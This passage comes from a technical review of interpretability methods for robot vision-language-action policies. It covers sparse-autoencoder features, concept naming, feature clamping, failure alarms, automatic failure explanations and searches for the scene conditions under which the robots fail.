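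The most disputed choice is whether the SAE should handle tokens separately or as an average. Swann and colleagues average across tokens because a robot makes one decision per time step and single image patches carry little meaning. Storage was also a problem, because the π0.5 backbone processes nearly 800 tokens per step, 768 of them from images, and saving them all for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 episodes. But a feature present at only one token contributes about 1/800 of its strength to the average. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also found that reconstruction preserves the policy's movements only if the SAE handles each token separately.

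A larger dictionary has room for more features, but many may never activate. Swann and colleagues saw this happen when they tried larger dictionaries, and kept theirs the same size as the layer.

The choice of episodes limits which failures the features can describe. If the gripper never closes on air in the training data, the SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for it. LIBERO's human demonstrations contain few such mistakes. Swann and colleagues deliberately included 250 failures among their 2,000 episodes from DROID, a large collection of real-robot episodes from many places.

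### Sorting general features from memorised ones

Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it activates on the same event in many scenes, such as a gripper closing on any object, and memorised if it activates only in a few nearly identical episodes. They concluded that the great majority of features are memorised.

They first labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand, looking at when each was active and at the matching camera images, and left out ambiguous cases. They then fitted a logistic classifier to four statistics. Coverage c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. Onset count o is how often it switches on, averaged over those episodes. Peak strength a is its average maximum, and run length l is the average share of the episode that each activation lasts. For LIBERO the result was

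P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·l).

The classifier labelled only 32 of 2,044 active features in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone as general. Memorised features can still be meaningful to a person. Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of the 120 features in a hand-checked sample.

The formula undercounts general features, as they acknowledge. One feature is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the task, while the arm is near its home position. Because it switches on only once per episode, the formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. With these weights, a feature that switches on once per episode would need a peak strength of about 1 to be classed as general, even if it appeared in every episode. This feature's peak strength was 0.037. Another feature, from the DROID model, responds to grasping many kinds of lids in many scenes, but the classifier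 also labelled it memorised because few episodes involve lids.

Swann and colleagues put more weight on comparing datasets. The memorised share averaged 97.4% for LIBERO and 89.2% for DROID, but they fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, so part of the difference could come from the classifiers.

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) found a much lower share for π0.5. It used the same four statistics plus three about the future, such as whether a feature's activity predicts the next movements. Its classifier sorted features into memorised, reactive (following the current situation in many episodes) and predictive.

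| Policy | Activations | Memorised (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Language model, five layers | 99.6 | Swann and colleagues |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone, four layers | 97.4 | Swann and colleagues |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone, four layers | 89.2 | Swann and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Current images | 64.1 | Mai and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Actions | 44.4 | Mai and colleagues |
| X-VLA | Current images | 99.4 | Mai and colleagues |
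| X-VLA | Actions | 36.5 | Mai and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA | Current images | 10.3 | Mai and colleagues |
| Cosmos Policy | Current images | 83.7 | Mai and colleagues |

The last two rows are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. LingBot-VA predicts future images before choosing a movement. Of its features for current images, 17.0% were predictive, compared with at most 1.2% in the three VLAs. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because Mai and colleagues tested LingBot-VA only on LIBERO's Long suite. Predictive features could give a red team earlier warning of a failure, but Mai and colleagues did not test that, and they describe their evidence as associative.

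Memorised features are also worth examining during red-teaming. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm reach for the place where a missing bottle usually stood. A feature tied to that training scene might be active when this happens. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns when a policy relies on memorised movements, but did not build one.

### Naming features by a fixed rule

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the averaging and the naming by hand make so many features look memorised. Their method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts. State concepts, such as "bowl grasped", describe the situation, and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next", describe the coming action. The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

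Precision and recall measure how well a concept fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. A feature needs a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 activations to be named. Weak activations are often less specific, so each concept is tested with four thresholds for counting the feature as active: zero, 10%, 20% and 30% of its highest recorded activation. If several combinations of concept and threshold qualify, the concept from the combination with the highest recall becomes the name.

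For example, suppose a feature is active 400 times at the lowest threshold and the gripper closes next in 300 of those cases, giving a precision of 0.75, which is too low. At the 20% threshold, the feature is active 200 times and the gripper closes next in 188 of them, giving a precision of 0.94. If the gripper closes next 1,000 times in all, recall is 0.188, so the feature is named "gripper closing next".

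The name must then pass again, unchanged, on held-out episodes. The activations must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names using nine tasks and twelve starting states, then tested them on eight new starting states and a tenth task.

Depending on the dictionary, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at the new starting states, and some also kept them on the new task. Single neurons, random directions and an SAE fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that held. For π0.5 in LIBERO, the SAE yielded names for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activation coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions. The SAE's advantage was greatest for state concepts.

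The names were also fairly stable. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that, for one SAE setup on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between runs with different random starts. That figure covers all features and a far larger dictionary, so the difference doesn't show that robot policies are more stable. Features good enough to name may simply be the ones that reappear.

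### What would settle the dispute

The two results conflict less than they seem to. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features, or under 0.4%, kept their names at new starting states. Swann and colleagues labelled 8 of 1,775 active features in layer 8 as general, or about 0.45%. MIND found a greater number of useful features, but they were not a larger share of its dictionary. An unnamed feature may track something missing from the list, so it is not necessarily memorised.

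A feature can also keep its name when it is tied to one scene. Suppose it is active only when the robot grasps the bowl in one particular task. That task's eight new starting states can provide the required five episodes, and because it is one of nine tasks, it can also provide the required 5% recall. The tenth task is a better test, but Swann and colleagues note that all ten tasks in the Spatial suite share a base scene, as do all ten in the Object suite. In these suites, the tenth task therefore doesn't test the feature in a new scene.

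Neither group has isolated the effect of averaging. Ahmed and colleagues removed several parts of MIND to measure their importance, but did not try averaging the tokens. Swann and colleagues tested separate tokens and found fewer than ten general features per layer, but they still merged each camera image into a single vector, so features for individual patches could not appear.

A fair test would be to train two SAEs on the same OpenVLA episodes, using the same layer and dictionary size. One would train on token averages and the other on separate tokens. Both the four-statistic classifier and MIND's naming rule would then be applied to each dictionary. If separate tokens yielded many more general features under either measure, averaging would be the main cause of the dispute. If the result depended mostly on the measure, the dispute would be largely about definitions. The test scenes should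 vary in objects and background as well as in starting positions.

The assumption that each feature is a single direction may also matter. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) lets a feature occupy a small block of directions, such as three for the position of the hand. An ordinary SAE tends to split a quantity like this among many features, each covering part of its range. Some of these features might look memorised only because the hand visits that part of the table in few episodes.

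That study trained both kinds of dictionary on about 52 million token vectors from a policy called MolmoAct2, so its SAEs had far more data than earlier ones. The blocks were better than the SAE features at tracking facts such as the hand's position. When the researchers tried to redirect the arm to another object by editing features for image patches, they needed about 20 blocks or 36 SAE features. The SAE features reproduced 97.3% of the desired effect, and the blocks 84.6%. Each block uses three numbers, so 20 blocks amount to about 60 numbers, and the edit was not clearly smaller with blocks.

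### Linking features to events in the movement

MIND can only find concepts on a predefined list. Jin and colleagues need no such list because they look for features whose activity changes at important moments in an episode.

The software reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few keyframes, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. It groups similar keyframes within each task using the images, the robot's state and the time. It then scores every feature on whether its activity spikes, rises or falls around each group. A vision-language model adds a short description of each event, but these descriptions do not affect the ranking.

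To test the ranking, they set one feature at a time to zero during new episodes. In OpenVLA's last layer, zeroing the features that best matched events, five in all, lowered the success rate by an average of 19.2 points. Zeroing five features chosen for being highly active throughout the task lowered it by 4.5 points, and zeroing random features had almost no effect. At least in this policy, the timing of a feature's activity therefore predicts its effect on success better than its average strength does.

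The ranking was less useful for π0.5. Removing any one feature from the backbone had little effect. In the action expert, removing a single top feature usually brought the success rate close to zero, whichever ranking had selected it. An effect this broad is weak evidence of what the feature represents. Effects were also broad in OpenVLA, where event-selected features affected other tasks in the suite about as much as the tasks they came from.

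The software discards any group of events that appears in fewer than half of a task's episodes, which would remove a rare failure such as the missed bowl. A red team would need to change this step, and grouping failed episodes separately might preserve such failures. As Jin and colleagues point out, the software would still miss events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

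### Clamping a named feature

A feature's name describes only what is usually true when the feature is active. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the policy ran.

On OpenVLA, clamping the feature for a direction raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 movement concepts. Other features and random directions never raised it by more than 0.08. The exception was downward movement on two suites, where the share rose only from 0.34 to 0.68 on one and from 0.35 to 0.54 on the other.

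Clamping a named feature in π0.5 moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for movement along +x cut the share of steps with that movement from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues then examined the gradient, the direction of activation change that most increases a movement. All nine named features they tested pointed slightly away from it, at angles of about 95 to 105 degrees, and so did supervised probes for the same movements. They conclude that the names are right and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in this reversed way.

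That is plausible, since the probes show the same reversal. But angles so close to 90 degrees also mean that most of each feature's direction has little immediate effect on the movement. A direction can predict an action very well and still be poor for controlling it, so a red team can't assume that strengthening a feature will produce more of what its name describes.

Swann and colleagues report similarly mixed results. When they added the direction of a feature for lining up a grasp, π0.5 hovered above the object instead of picking it up in all three tasks they tried. But many other features whose meaning seemed clear from their activity had weak or unpredictable effects.

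### An alarm that splits into named parts

MIND also uses its named features to detect failures. At each frame, it records five numbers for every named feature: whether it is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16 frames. These numbers form a vector z, from which a linear alarm computes the score s = w·z + w₀. The alarm goes off once the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

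If z̄ is the average vector in successful episodes and s̄ its score, the difference splits exactly into one term per number:

s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is active in none of the recent frames instead of the usual 60%, it contributes −3 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.8 to the score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and is active in 50% of frames instead of the usual 20%, it contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Together they raise the score by 2.4, mostly because of the missing grasp.

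The table compares a monitor on the named features with the same kind of monitor on the full activation. False alarms are the share of successful episodes in which an alarm went off.

| Policy and test | AUROC, full activation | AUROC, named features | False alarms, full activation (%) | False alarms, named features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7 | 5 |
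| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7 | 5 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4 | 4 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6 | 3 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13 | 13 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13 | 0 |

Named features lose little accuracy, and they let a person see what the alarm responded to. On π0.5 in LIBERO, they also caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, at a median of 10 steps after things went wrong instead of 25. However, the AUROC difference is too small to matter, and halving the false alarms means about three instead of five in 88 successful test episodes. The monitor was also tree-based, so the exact linear split doesn't apply to it.

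Episode length may inflate the high LIBERO scores, as it can for the earlier probes. MIND does not use the step number as an input, but a feature that stays active for a long time can still indicate it. Ahmed and colleagues compared their alarm with a rule that goes off when an episode outlasts 95% of successful ones. On π0.5, that rule went off 158 steps after the failure began, so MIND does more than measure time. However, they did not compare the two methods' AUROCs.

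The LingBot-VLA tests remove this problem by scoring only the opening frames, where episode length can't help predict failure. The AUROCs are much lower, partly because most pot-lifting failures happen after those frames, whereas every failure to press the bell should already be developing during them.

On the real robot, the results for both main monitors are compatible with guessing. The AUROC interval for the named features runs from 0.44 to 0.95 on the pot task and from 0.33 to 0.86 on the cups task. Ahmed and colleagues blame the recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. When they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of episodes, the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, which suggests that the small sample isn't the main cause. One variant reached 0.84 on the pot task and caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, but it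 was the best of several they tried.

### From the alarm to a diagnosis

In the last step, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns the alarm into a short note. It receives the instruction, when each named concept was active, what successful episodes have usually achieved by then, and the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. It may mention only concepts from this record.

Ahmed and colleagues use the missed bowl as their main example. A video can't show whether the policy decided to close the gripper too early or misjudged the bowl's location. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND attributes the miss to a decision to close too early. If the policy had wrongly treated the gripper as close to the bowl, both features should be active.

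The reasoning depends on "gripper near bowl" reflecting the policy's estimate. But the naming rule selected that feature because it matched the true position in the simulator. In most episodes the estimate and the truth agree, so a match with the true position doesn't show which of them the feature follows. A feature that followed the truth would be inactive in both kinds of failure, and MIND would report an early closure for both. Testers could check which one the feature follows by making the policy misjudge the location, for example by moving the camera, and seeing whether the feature becomes active at the wrong place.

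An inactive feature is also weak evidence by itself that the policy didn't represent a concept. Naming a feature requires a recall of only 0.05, so a feature named "bowl grasped" could be inactive during 95% of real grasps. It helps that MIND can combine several features for one concept, but any claim that the policy never represented the concept should include their joint recall. The clamping tests on OpenVLA don't resolve this either, because they covered movements and a rotation but not closing the gripper.

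The notes are mostly faithful to the record. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record. The diagnoses were much less reliable. When checked against the simulator, the notes had the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases (2 of 19 on Spatial, 9 of 14 on Object and 4 of 15 on Goal). A mechanical rule using the same record was right in 16. On the real robot, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that could be checked, and the rule was right for 4.

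The language model therefore made the record easier to read without making the diagnosis more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in their list of concepts, which does not cover all the phases that distinguish one type of failure from another. On the robot, for instance, features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the hand never grasped it, so the notes confused failures to pick up the lid with failures to put it down.

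## Writing and scoring automatic explanations of failures

MIND can describe a failure only with concepts from its list. A vision-language model can describe a recording in its own words, so it could also report events that nobody thought to list. Some researchers show such a model short clips in which an internal feature of the robot's network becomes more active. They can then check the model's description against the feature's activity in new episodes. Other researchers show the model video of whole failed episodes. Those descriptions aren't tied to the network's internal activity, so researchers usually check whether a human expert names the same cause.

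### Scoring a description by what it predicts

The scoring method comes from work on text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in an older language model, GPT-2, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

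*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) uses a simpler method called detection scoring, in which a judge model receives a description and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the feature. An SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so a good description mainly has to predict when the feature is active at all. Each test used 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 100 that didn't.

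They estimate that detection is also much cheaper, at about $590 to score 100,000 features with Llama 70B, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to predict every activation. Both kinds of score agreed about equally well with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60.

The choice of examples affects both the description and its score. When the explaining model received only the strongest activations, it wrote precise descriptions that missed many of the weaker ones, and a test that used only strong activations would not reveal this.

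The score for a single feature is also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored features from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, and for one model its average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when new examples were drawn from the same collection, lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in scores for one model and 7% for the other. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the descriptions affected the scores far less. These experiments used text, but they suggest that for robots, too, the average score over many descriptions is more reliable than the score of any one.

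### From an outcome to a described feature

Rogers and colleagues applied detection scoring to robot failures in October 2026. They used the same 500 OpenVLA episodes as for their failure predictor. Their SAE has 2,048 features and keeps the 64 strongest at each step.

Each episode received a score for each feature, equal to the feature's highest average strength over any 40 consecutive steps. The next step was to count the successes among each feature's 30 highest-scoring episodes, to find features linked to the outcome. The lowest count was one success, for four features, and the highest was 28, for feature 1578.

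The next step was to find the moment in each episode when the feature rises. The software scales and smooths the feature's strength a, then compares the 15 steps after each moment t with the 15 steps before it:

c(t) = median of a from t to t + 15 − median of a from t − 15 to t.

If the median is 0.1 before a moment and 0.7 after it, the contrast is 0.6. A spike lasting one step hardly changes either median, so only a sustained rise produces a large contrast. The software picks the most prominent rise in each episode without using the episode's outcome, then adds 15 steps of video on either side.

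Feature 480, one of the four linked to failure, is an example. Among the failed attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, it was strongest in three, and the clips selected from those three come at different times but look alike. The hand reaches the middle pot and stays in contact with it, but never carries it to the stove. The feature's activation then stays high while the robot hardly moves.

A vision-language model receives the three strongest clips for a feature in one task, and one successful episode for comparison, and describes what the clips have in common. Rogers and colleagues did this for four features linked to failure and four linked to success. This produced 12 descriptions, because some features had enough clips in more than one task. The model also labelled how each pattern relates to the outcome. It labelled nine of the 12 as ordinary progress on the task, one as unclear,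 and two, both for feature 480, as early indicators of failure.

### The descriptions of failure score worst

In the test, a judge model received only a feature's description and rated how well each held-out clip matched it. The AUROC measured how well these ratings separated clips with high feature activity from those with low activity. It averaged 0.76 over the 12 descriptions, compared with 0.58 when the judge received a description of a different feature.

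This comparison with shuffled descriptions is essential because a vague description can score well. The description of feature 132, about placing a book in a caddy, scored 0.97, but another feature's description scored 0.92 on the same clips. Several features in that task evidently respond to similar movements.

The average also differs greatly between the two kinds of feature. It is 0.90 for the six descriptions of success features and 0.62 for the six descriptions of failure features. The table lists the failure features.

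| Feature | Task | Generated description, shortened | AUROC | AUROC with another feature's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | Two moka pots on the stove | Grasp stalls after the hand reaches the pot | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 480 | Stove on, one moka pot on it | Arm moves toward the pot's handle without holding the pot | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 480 | Mug in the microwave | Hand holds or touches the mug and moves it toward the open microwave | 0.65 | 0.50 |
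| 467 | Two moka pots on the stove | Gripper hovers near the handle without moving the pot | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 35 | Two moka pots on the stove | Empty arm swings right before touching anything | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 850 | Two moka pots on the stove | Open gripper approaches the middle pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The failure features' correct descriptions scored on average 0.10 higher than shuffled ones, which were taken from other features. Without feature 35, the advantage fell to 0.03. Feature 35's own description did little better than guessing, but its shuffled description scored 0.07, so the judge ranked the clips almost exactly backwards. For feature 850, the shuffled description predicted the activity far better than the correct one.

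Each pair had only about 24 clips, so an individual AUROC could be off by 0.2 in either direction. Rogers and colleagues therefore consider the method validated on average but treat each description as a hypothesis. That is fair for the success features, but the scores give little reason yet to believe the method works for the failure features, which matter most to a red team.

One possible cause is that the explaining model was given only the three strongest clips. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on strong examples miss weaker activity. Adding clips of moderate activity might produce better descriptions, and this is easy to test.

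### A failure feature or a hard task

A feature can have 29 failures among its top 30 episodes without tracking failure. For features 850, 35 and 467, all 30 episodes came from a single task, evidently the one with two moka pots, which OpenVLA fails 88% of the time. A feature that responded only to the sight of two moka pots would have about 26 failures in its top 30.

Three more failures than expected by chance is not very surprising. The task has 50 episodes, six of them successful, and a random 30 would include at most one success about 3% of the time. If 100 of the 2,048 features were specific to this task but unrelated to the outcome, about three would therefore look as closely linked to failure as these do. Two of the success features have the same problem. Their top episodes came from the book task, where OpenVLA succeeds 80% of the time, and a random 30 episodes from that task would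 include at least 27 successes about 4% of the time.

Such coincidences are more likely because failed episodes run longer. An episode's score is the feature's highest average strength over any 40 steps, so a longer episode has more chances to score high. This pushes failed episodes toward the top of the list for any feature whose strength varies over time.

Feature 480 is more convincing because its top 30 episodes come from four tasks. Its clips also include some from the task with one moka pot, which OpenVLA completes 62% of the time. A hard task alone is therefore a less likely explanation, though how much less likely depends on how many of the 30 episodes came from the task with two pots.

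The ranking also needs a test on new episodes. Feature 480 was active in 303 episodes, so the ranking must have included far more than the 95 episodes that Rogers and colleagues held out. A better test would choose features using one set of episodes and count failures in another. It would compare episodes of the same task, and only up to the step where the shortest one ended.

Even a confirmed feature might reveal little about the policy's decisions, because all of these features come from layer 0, close to the output of the image encoders. A feature at this layer may register that the gripper is beside a pot without reflecting what the policy will do next. Layer 0 features are probably also easier to describe from video, since whatever activates them is visible. Repeating the procedure at a later layer, such as layer 20, where MIND found features for upcoming movements, would show whether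 the descriptions are still accurate for features that concern decisions.

### The point of no return

A description of a failure is more useful if it covers the time when the episode could still have gone well. To find that time, Rogers and colleagues saved the full state of the simulator, restarted failed episodes from many moments, and let the policy continue four times from each. OpenVLA had always taken its most probable action in the original episodes. Doing so again would only have replayed the failure, so the researchers sampled from its action probabilities in the restarts.

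The share of restarts that succeed estimates how recoverable a moment is. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment from which this share stays at or below 0.1. With four restarts per moment, this means all four fail at every tested moment from then on.

Their failure predictor's alarms are in time only if they come before the point of no return. The median successful warning came 190 steps before that point at a threshold of 0.5 and 70 steps before it at 0.9. When they scored only the steps before that point, the SAE features had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.81 over all steps. Part of the higher figure therefore seems to come from recognising failures that the policy could no longer avoid. Sudden jumps in the predicted risk were even less useful as warnings, since 83% of them came after the share of successful restarts had fallen to 0.1 or below.

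These estimates are rough. If the policy has a 25% chance of succeeding from some moment, all four restarts will still fail 32% of the time. A restart also gets only the steps that remained in the original episode. Restarts with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with 200 left. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded failures whose point of no return came after step 420, and computed the AUROC of 0.71 on the remaining 25 of the 51 held-out failures.

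Random sampling also changes the outcome. In one episode, the arm was stuck against the roof of the microwave from about step 207, but the sampled movements sometimes shook it loose, which delayed the measured point. In other episodes, the sampled movements made the arm drop things. The method measures only whether this policy can recover, though a person nearby could free the arm at any time.

Restarts could also help interpret feature 480. If its activation rises at a point where some restarts still succeed, the stalled grasp may be an early stage of the failure. If it rises only after the point where all restarts fail, the robot is already stuck when the feature activates, and the cause must come earlier in the episode.

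### Building a list of failure types from video

Most organisations that run robots have videos of failures but no recorded activations. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) turns such videos into a list of recurring failure types without using labels for the types.

The software requires the time of each failure. It starts from the frame at that time and works backward and forward, keeping a frame only when it looks different enough from the last one kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro then summarises the scene and the robot's actions and proposes a cause. A second language model, o4-mini, sorts the proposed causes into groups, each with a name, a description and keywords. The groups depend on how the request is worded, so the model sorts the causes several times with different wordings and merges the results. It then assigns each failure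 to one or more groups or marks it as an outlier.

They tested this on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated and 30 real episodes of failed kitchen tasks for which experts had written down the cause. A language model judged that the proposed cause matched the expert's in 76% of the simulated episodes and 57% (17 of 30) of the real ones. With so few real episodes, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. Selecting frames helped, since taking them at a fixed rate gave at most 69% on the simulated episodes and 43% on the real ones.

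The groups looked better than the individual explanations. They covered all eight of the experts' failure types, again as judged by a language model. A list of groups can include every correct type even when many episodes are assigned to the wrong one. A red team could therefore use the list as a set of ideas to test, but should be more careful with the counts, because wrongly explained episodes also distort how common each type appears to be.

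The method may do worse on VLAs. Gemini also received the list of actions the robot had planned and carried out, and a missing or misplaced step in a plan shows the error directly. OpenVLA produces no such plan, but π0.5 writes its current subtask as text, which could partly replace one.

The lists can still help in choosing training data. Gupta and colleagues applied the method to a robot that navigates offices and found failure types such as thin protruding objects and blank walls. Training on 40,000 extra samples from places with these features reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. For this purpose, the explanations had to identify difficult places but didn't have to be right about what happened inside the network.

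### Detectors that watch the video

Failures have to be identified before they can be explained, and most real tasks have no success formula like LIBERO's. Two vision-language models have been trained to identify failures, and they catch different kinds.

Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) checks a robot's plans and individual actions. It was trained on more than 36,000 examples, made mostly by altering successful demonstrations. Planning errors include a wrong object, a missing step and steps in the wrong order. Execution errors include a gripper that doesn't close, a grasp that misses and an object that ends up in the wrong place. To check an action, Guardian compares images from before and after it, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether the action succeeded. On three sets of real recordings that it had not trained on, it judged 77% to 86% of actions correctly.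 GPT-4o, without special training, scored 77% to 80%.

Images from before and after an action can't show why a robot failed to pick up a bowl, because closing the gripper too early and misjudging the bowl's location both end with a closed gripper and the bowl still on the table.

Pacaud and colleagues scored only Guardian's final decisions, so the accuracy figures also don't apply to its written reasoning. A larger model wrote the reasoning in the training examples, and its prompt already included the cause of the failure. On plans, training on reasoning gave most of the benefit even when the model didn't write any out. A version that trained on reasoning but gave only its decision was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the version that wrote out its reasoning and 78% for one that never trained on reasoning. The written reasoning may still help a planner that uses it to try again.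 In simulation, a robot's success rate rose from 45% without any checking to 51% with a checker that gave no reasoning and 54% with the full Guardian, but the difference between the two checkers is about the size of the variation between runs.

*I-FailSense* is a detector for failures in which the robot moves competently but doesn't follow the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT failed this way when Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce and it reached for the soup. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) created training examples for the detector by pairing a successful demonstration with a similar but wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a video in which the robot lifts the red one. On new examples from the same simulator, the detector was right 91% of the time. It outputs only whether the robot failed, so the explanation has to come from another source.

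I-FailSense also flagged 89% of failures in a different simulator, where about 85% of the test cases were control errors, such as an incomplete grasp or a missing rotation. That test contained no successful episodes, so it couldn't reveal false alarms, which limits it as evidence that the model works more broadly. Before any training on real video, the model caught about 92% of the mismatched episodes in real recordings when it had two camera views, but it also rejected about 68% of the successful ones. It may tend to answer "failure" when a scene looks unfamiliar. Training part of the model on real recordings raised its accuracy from 62% to 74%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that had no such training.

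### Explanations that fit the video but not the policy

A vision-language model that watched OpenVLA-OFT pick up the soup instead of the tomato sauce would probably write that the robot confused the two cans. Every frame would be consistent with that explanation, but Fei and colleagues' test without an instruction showed that the policy was mostly ignoring its instructions. Its developers therefore need training scenes in which different instructions require different movements, rather than the extra pictures of cans that would be needed if the robot had confused the cans.

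The same could happen with the salad dressing that Zhou and colleagues removed. The arm goes accurately to where the bottle stood during training, but because the gripper closes on nothing, the failure looks like a poorly aimed grasp.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models can give plausible but incorrect explanations. Their agreement scores cannot measure whether an explanation is wrong about the policy, because the experts also judged what was visible. The real episodes in RoboFail had no policy to explain because, as Pacaud and colleagues point out, a person was steering the arm by remote control.

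Models that answer questions about pictures offer more direct evidence. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, showed several of these models driving scenes and asked whether the car should stop, slow down or continue. When asked separately what was in the scenes, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised most of the objects, even though it chose the wrong action in at least 80% of those scenes. For many of its errors with an obstacle in the lane, the explanation that it didn't see the obstacle would therefore be wrong.

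Descriptions based on internal features are more likely to avoid such mistakes, but only if the features reflect something the video doesn't show. The layer 0 features probably don't meet that condition. MIND's notes draw on decision features from a deeper layer, but they were still wrong about the type of failure in most of the OpenVLA cases.

### Turning a description into a condition

A red team can use a description without first determining what happened inside the policy. It can turn the description into a prediction about which scenes will cause failure, then test the prediction.

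Chaudhary and colleagues give a definition that suits this purpose. They describe scenes using a list of concepts, such as "barrier", "far away" and "fog". For a set of concepts C, let f(C) be the probability that the model fails on a random scene containing all of them. C is a failure mode if

f(C) ≥ τ,

where they set the threshold τ at 60%. Their system, Revelio, estimates f(C) from five scenes, so three wrong answers are enough.

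Revelio looks for such sets in two ways. The first starts with single concepts and adds more, at each stage keeping five sets that differ from each other and on which the tested model fails most often. The second also fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which set to try next. When each method tried 200 sets of driving concepts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% of the first method's sets and 27% of the second's met the threshold, compared with 5% of sets chosen at random.

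Five scenes are too few to confirm a failure mode. A set with a true failure rate of 20% produces at least three failures in five about 6% of the time, so a search through 200 such sets would report about 12 by chance. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore retested the ten worst sets from each search on 20 new scenes per set. With the second search method, average failure rates in the driving tests remained high, between 94% and 100% for every model. For questions about household hazards, the averages ranged from 27% to 75%. Some of those searches had found fewer than ten failure modes, so their ten worst sets included some that had never met the threshold.

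Luck does not explain the most extreme drop. With the first search method, more than 8% of the household sets that Revelio tried on Claude Sonnet met the threshold, yet the ten worst averaged only 2% on new scenes. A set with a true rate of 2% would meet the threshold about once in 10,000 tries. Something else must have changed, perhaps the generated images or the accompanying question. A tester should therefore keep the exact scenes and instructions from the search as well as the description.

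Revelio shows a model one image and asks one question, so its definition needs adjusting for robots. Many generated descriptions are about behaviour, such as "the grasp stalls after the hand reaches the pot", which a tester can't set up in advance. The condition has to be true before the robot moves. For feature 480, a tester could check what the starting scenes of its strongest episodes have in common. If the pot's handle points away from the arm in these scenes, the condition could be "one moka pot, handle pointing away", which anyone can recreate.

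A fixed threshold of 60% doesn't work well for robots either, because some tasks are difficult under any conditions. OpenVLA fails 88% of its attempts with two moka pots, so even a harmless change, such as a different tablecloth, would count as a failure mode under this definition. The tester needs to compare the failure rate under a condition with the rate for the same task without it. With one moka pot, OpenVLA normally fails 38% of the time. If it failed 16 of 20 new episodes with the handle pointing away, that would be strong evidence that this condition makes failure more likely, since a failure rate of 38% would produce that many failures in less than one in a thousand sets of 20 episodes.

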